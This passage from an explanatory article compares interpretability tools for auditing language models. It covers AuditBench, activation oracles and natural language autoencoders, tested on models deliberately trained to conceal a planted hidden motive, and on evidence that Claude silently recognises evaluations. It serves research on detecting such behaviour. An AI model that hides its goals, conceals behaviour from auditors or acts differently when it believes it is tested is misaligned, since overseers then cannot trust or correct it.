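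Among models trained on conversations and given the stronger training in concealment, success averaged 22.2 per cent across the tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. On models with the stronger concealment training, tools that use hidden states did worse on average than chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type of model is most like those auditors will face in future. They also warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its hidden states, so even their hardest models may be easier to audit than a model whose problem developed gradually.

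The test's rules also help the investigator. The agent can assume there is a behaviour to find, and nine wrong guesses are not penalised if the tenth is right. A tool that always produces suspicions would be much less useful in a real audit. Including models without a planted behaviour would show how often the agent reports one anyway.

### Describing hidden states in sentences

Newer tools use a language model to describe the hidden state directly, without relying on separately named features. Activation oracles, one of the better tools in AuditBench, are language models trained to answer questions about a hidden state, such as "What language is this text in?" But the wording of a question can influence the answer. For example, if we ask whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may give a plausible "yes" without finding any evidence in the hidden state.

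Predictive Concept Decoders (Huang et al., 2025) restrict what such an answer can use. The system reduces the hidden state to a short list of active concepts, which it has learned for itself, then predicts the model's behaviour from that list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this ties the answers to the internal concepts. An auditor can see which concepts were available for an answer, which isn't possible with an ordinary oracle. But the concepts are latent dimensions, so their names can fail in the same ways as the names of SAE features.

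Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs neither a question nor a list of concepts. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a hidden state in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, as measured by the share of variance explained:

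1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h is the hidden state, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average hidden state. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

This goal doesn't require the description to be readable or true, so two copies of a language model could develop a private code. Early versions sometimes produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on readable summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on their ordinary meaning. Even at 0.8, the description leaves out a fifth of the variance, which may still affect the output, as with named directions.

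### What the 12 per cent result measures

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on the model with the fictional Oxford study. Without access to the training data, AI agents with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of runs. Agents without an NLA found it in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one correct report in ten runs is 72 to 80 per cent with an NLA and at most 26 per cent without one. The auditor would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten.

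The agents had no access to the training data, but the NLA had indirect access. Although the text used to train the NLA didn't include the invented documents, its verbaliser started as a copy of the target model, which had learned from them. The verbaliser's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, which could have come partly from its memory of the documents rather than from the hidden state. The SAE in the comparison was also trained only on general text, but it had no such memory. The source may not matter much to an auditor looking for leads, since the memory came from the model under audit, but it does matter if the auditor wants to claim that a particular hidden state contained the motive.

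Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also knew which part of the model to examine. They trained the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained about two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them. An auditor without this prior knowledge would have to try several layers and train a separate NLA for each.

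The scoring favoured evidence from inside the model more than the 2025 version did, because the researchers found that the earlier rules undervalued such evidence and added a rule that gives credit for it. They then checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand. The added rule also applied to reports based on SAEs, but SAEs didn't reliably raise the success rate. They revealed single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them. NLAs helped agents connect the habits to a motive but didn't significantly increase the number of habits found.

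Access to the right training data was still more useful than either tool. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, they often found those documents almost immediately, and adding an NLA did not help further. A developer auditing its own model should therefore search the data first. The NLA result matters more when the data are unavailable or don't directly describe the problem.

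### Fluent descriptions that are wrong

An NLA's descriptions can contain made-up details. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Such false statements remained common throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to tell true statements from false ones. Statements about a text's general theme were more often true than statements about names or quotations. For a text about Korean history, for example, a description might correctly identify the dynasty but name a source that the text never mentions. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent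 to show whether an individual statement was true.

These checks work because anyone can compare a statement about the text with the text itself. A statement about the model's reasoning, such as that it plans to deceive, can't be checked this way because there is no comparable text to read. Descriptions that are reliable for themes in a text may be less reliable for the model's motives. Because the verbaliser is itself a capable language model, it could also infer something from the hidden state that the original model never worked out.

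This uncertainty affects Anthropic's claim that Claude often recognises tests without saying so. The NLA gave signs of this on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The researchers counted a transcript if a description at any of 50 sampled tokens referred to an evaluation. One such description was "Consistent with swebench task format", which could simply mean that the task resembles a familiar benchmark. The low rate in ordinary conversations shows that the NLA's descriptions don't refer to tests indiscriminately, but it doesn't establish whether Claude or the verbaliser inferred that there was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using these percentages to compare situations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

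The best evidence that NLAs help with problems nobody planted comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Long before the answer began, the NLA's descriptions referred to the user as a native speaker of the other language. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. The researchers had already noticed the strange answers, so the NLA only helped them find the cause.

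NLAs also take a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. A trained NLA generates about 500 tokens of text for each hidden state, so running it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Scoring a hidden state against a named direction in Llama 3.1 8B takes only 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. An auditor could use the direction on every conversation and the NLA only on the few that need explaining.

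### The case for each approach

Supporters of latent features can object that named directions have done better mainly on tests that suit them. AxBench and the DeepMind study both began with a concept and labelled examples of it, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem doesn't have. A perfect detector of harmful intent wouldn't have revealed the brackets in DeepMind's data or the faulty translations in Anthropic's. On this view, SAEs and NLAs only need to suggest a few good hypotheses that nobody would otherwise have considered, and even a tool that is right in one run out of eight can do that.

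This reply is stronger for NLAs than for SAEs. SAEs helped little overall in AuditBench, and in the game with the Oxford study they helped reliably only when their training data contained the answer. But both tests used planted problems. SAEs might be more useful for problems spread widely through ordinary training data, where they have many examples to learn from.

Supporters of named directions can answer that fewer problems are now left off the list. Scherbakov and colleagues' method costs $0.48 a pair, so auditors can cheaply add hundreds of concepts, including vague ones such as concealment that would cover many specific schemes. Supporters can also add that a lead from an SAE or an NLA isn't a finding until somebody states it in words and tests it, and that a named direction is a convenient way to do both.

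To test their claim about evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a named-concept direction from a prompt telling the model that it was being tested and a matching prompt that didn't. Steering towards "being tested" increased the number of transcripts in which the NLA gave signs of test awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away from it reduced the number. On two of the evaluations, the model's own answers had never mentioned a test. The researchers also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, which made the NLA's signs of test awareness less frequent or left them unchanged. These checks required a specific concept to test, and the researchers had known about test awareness before they built the NLA.
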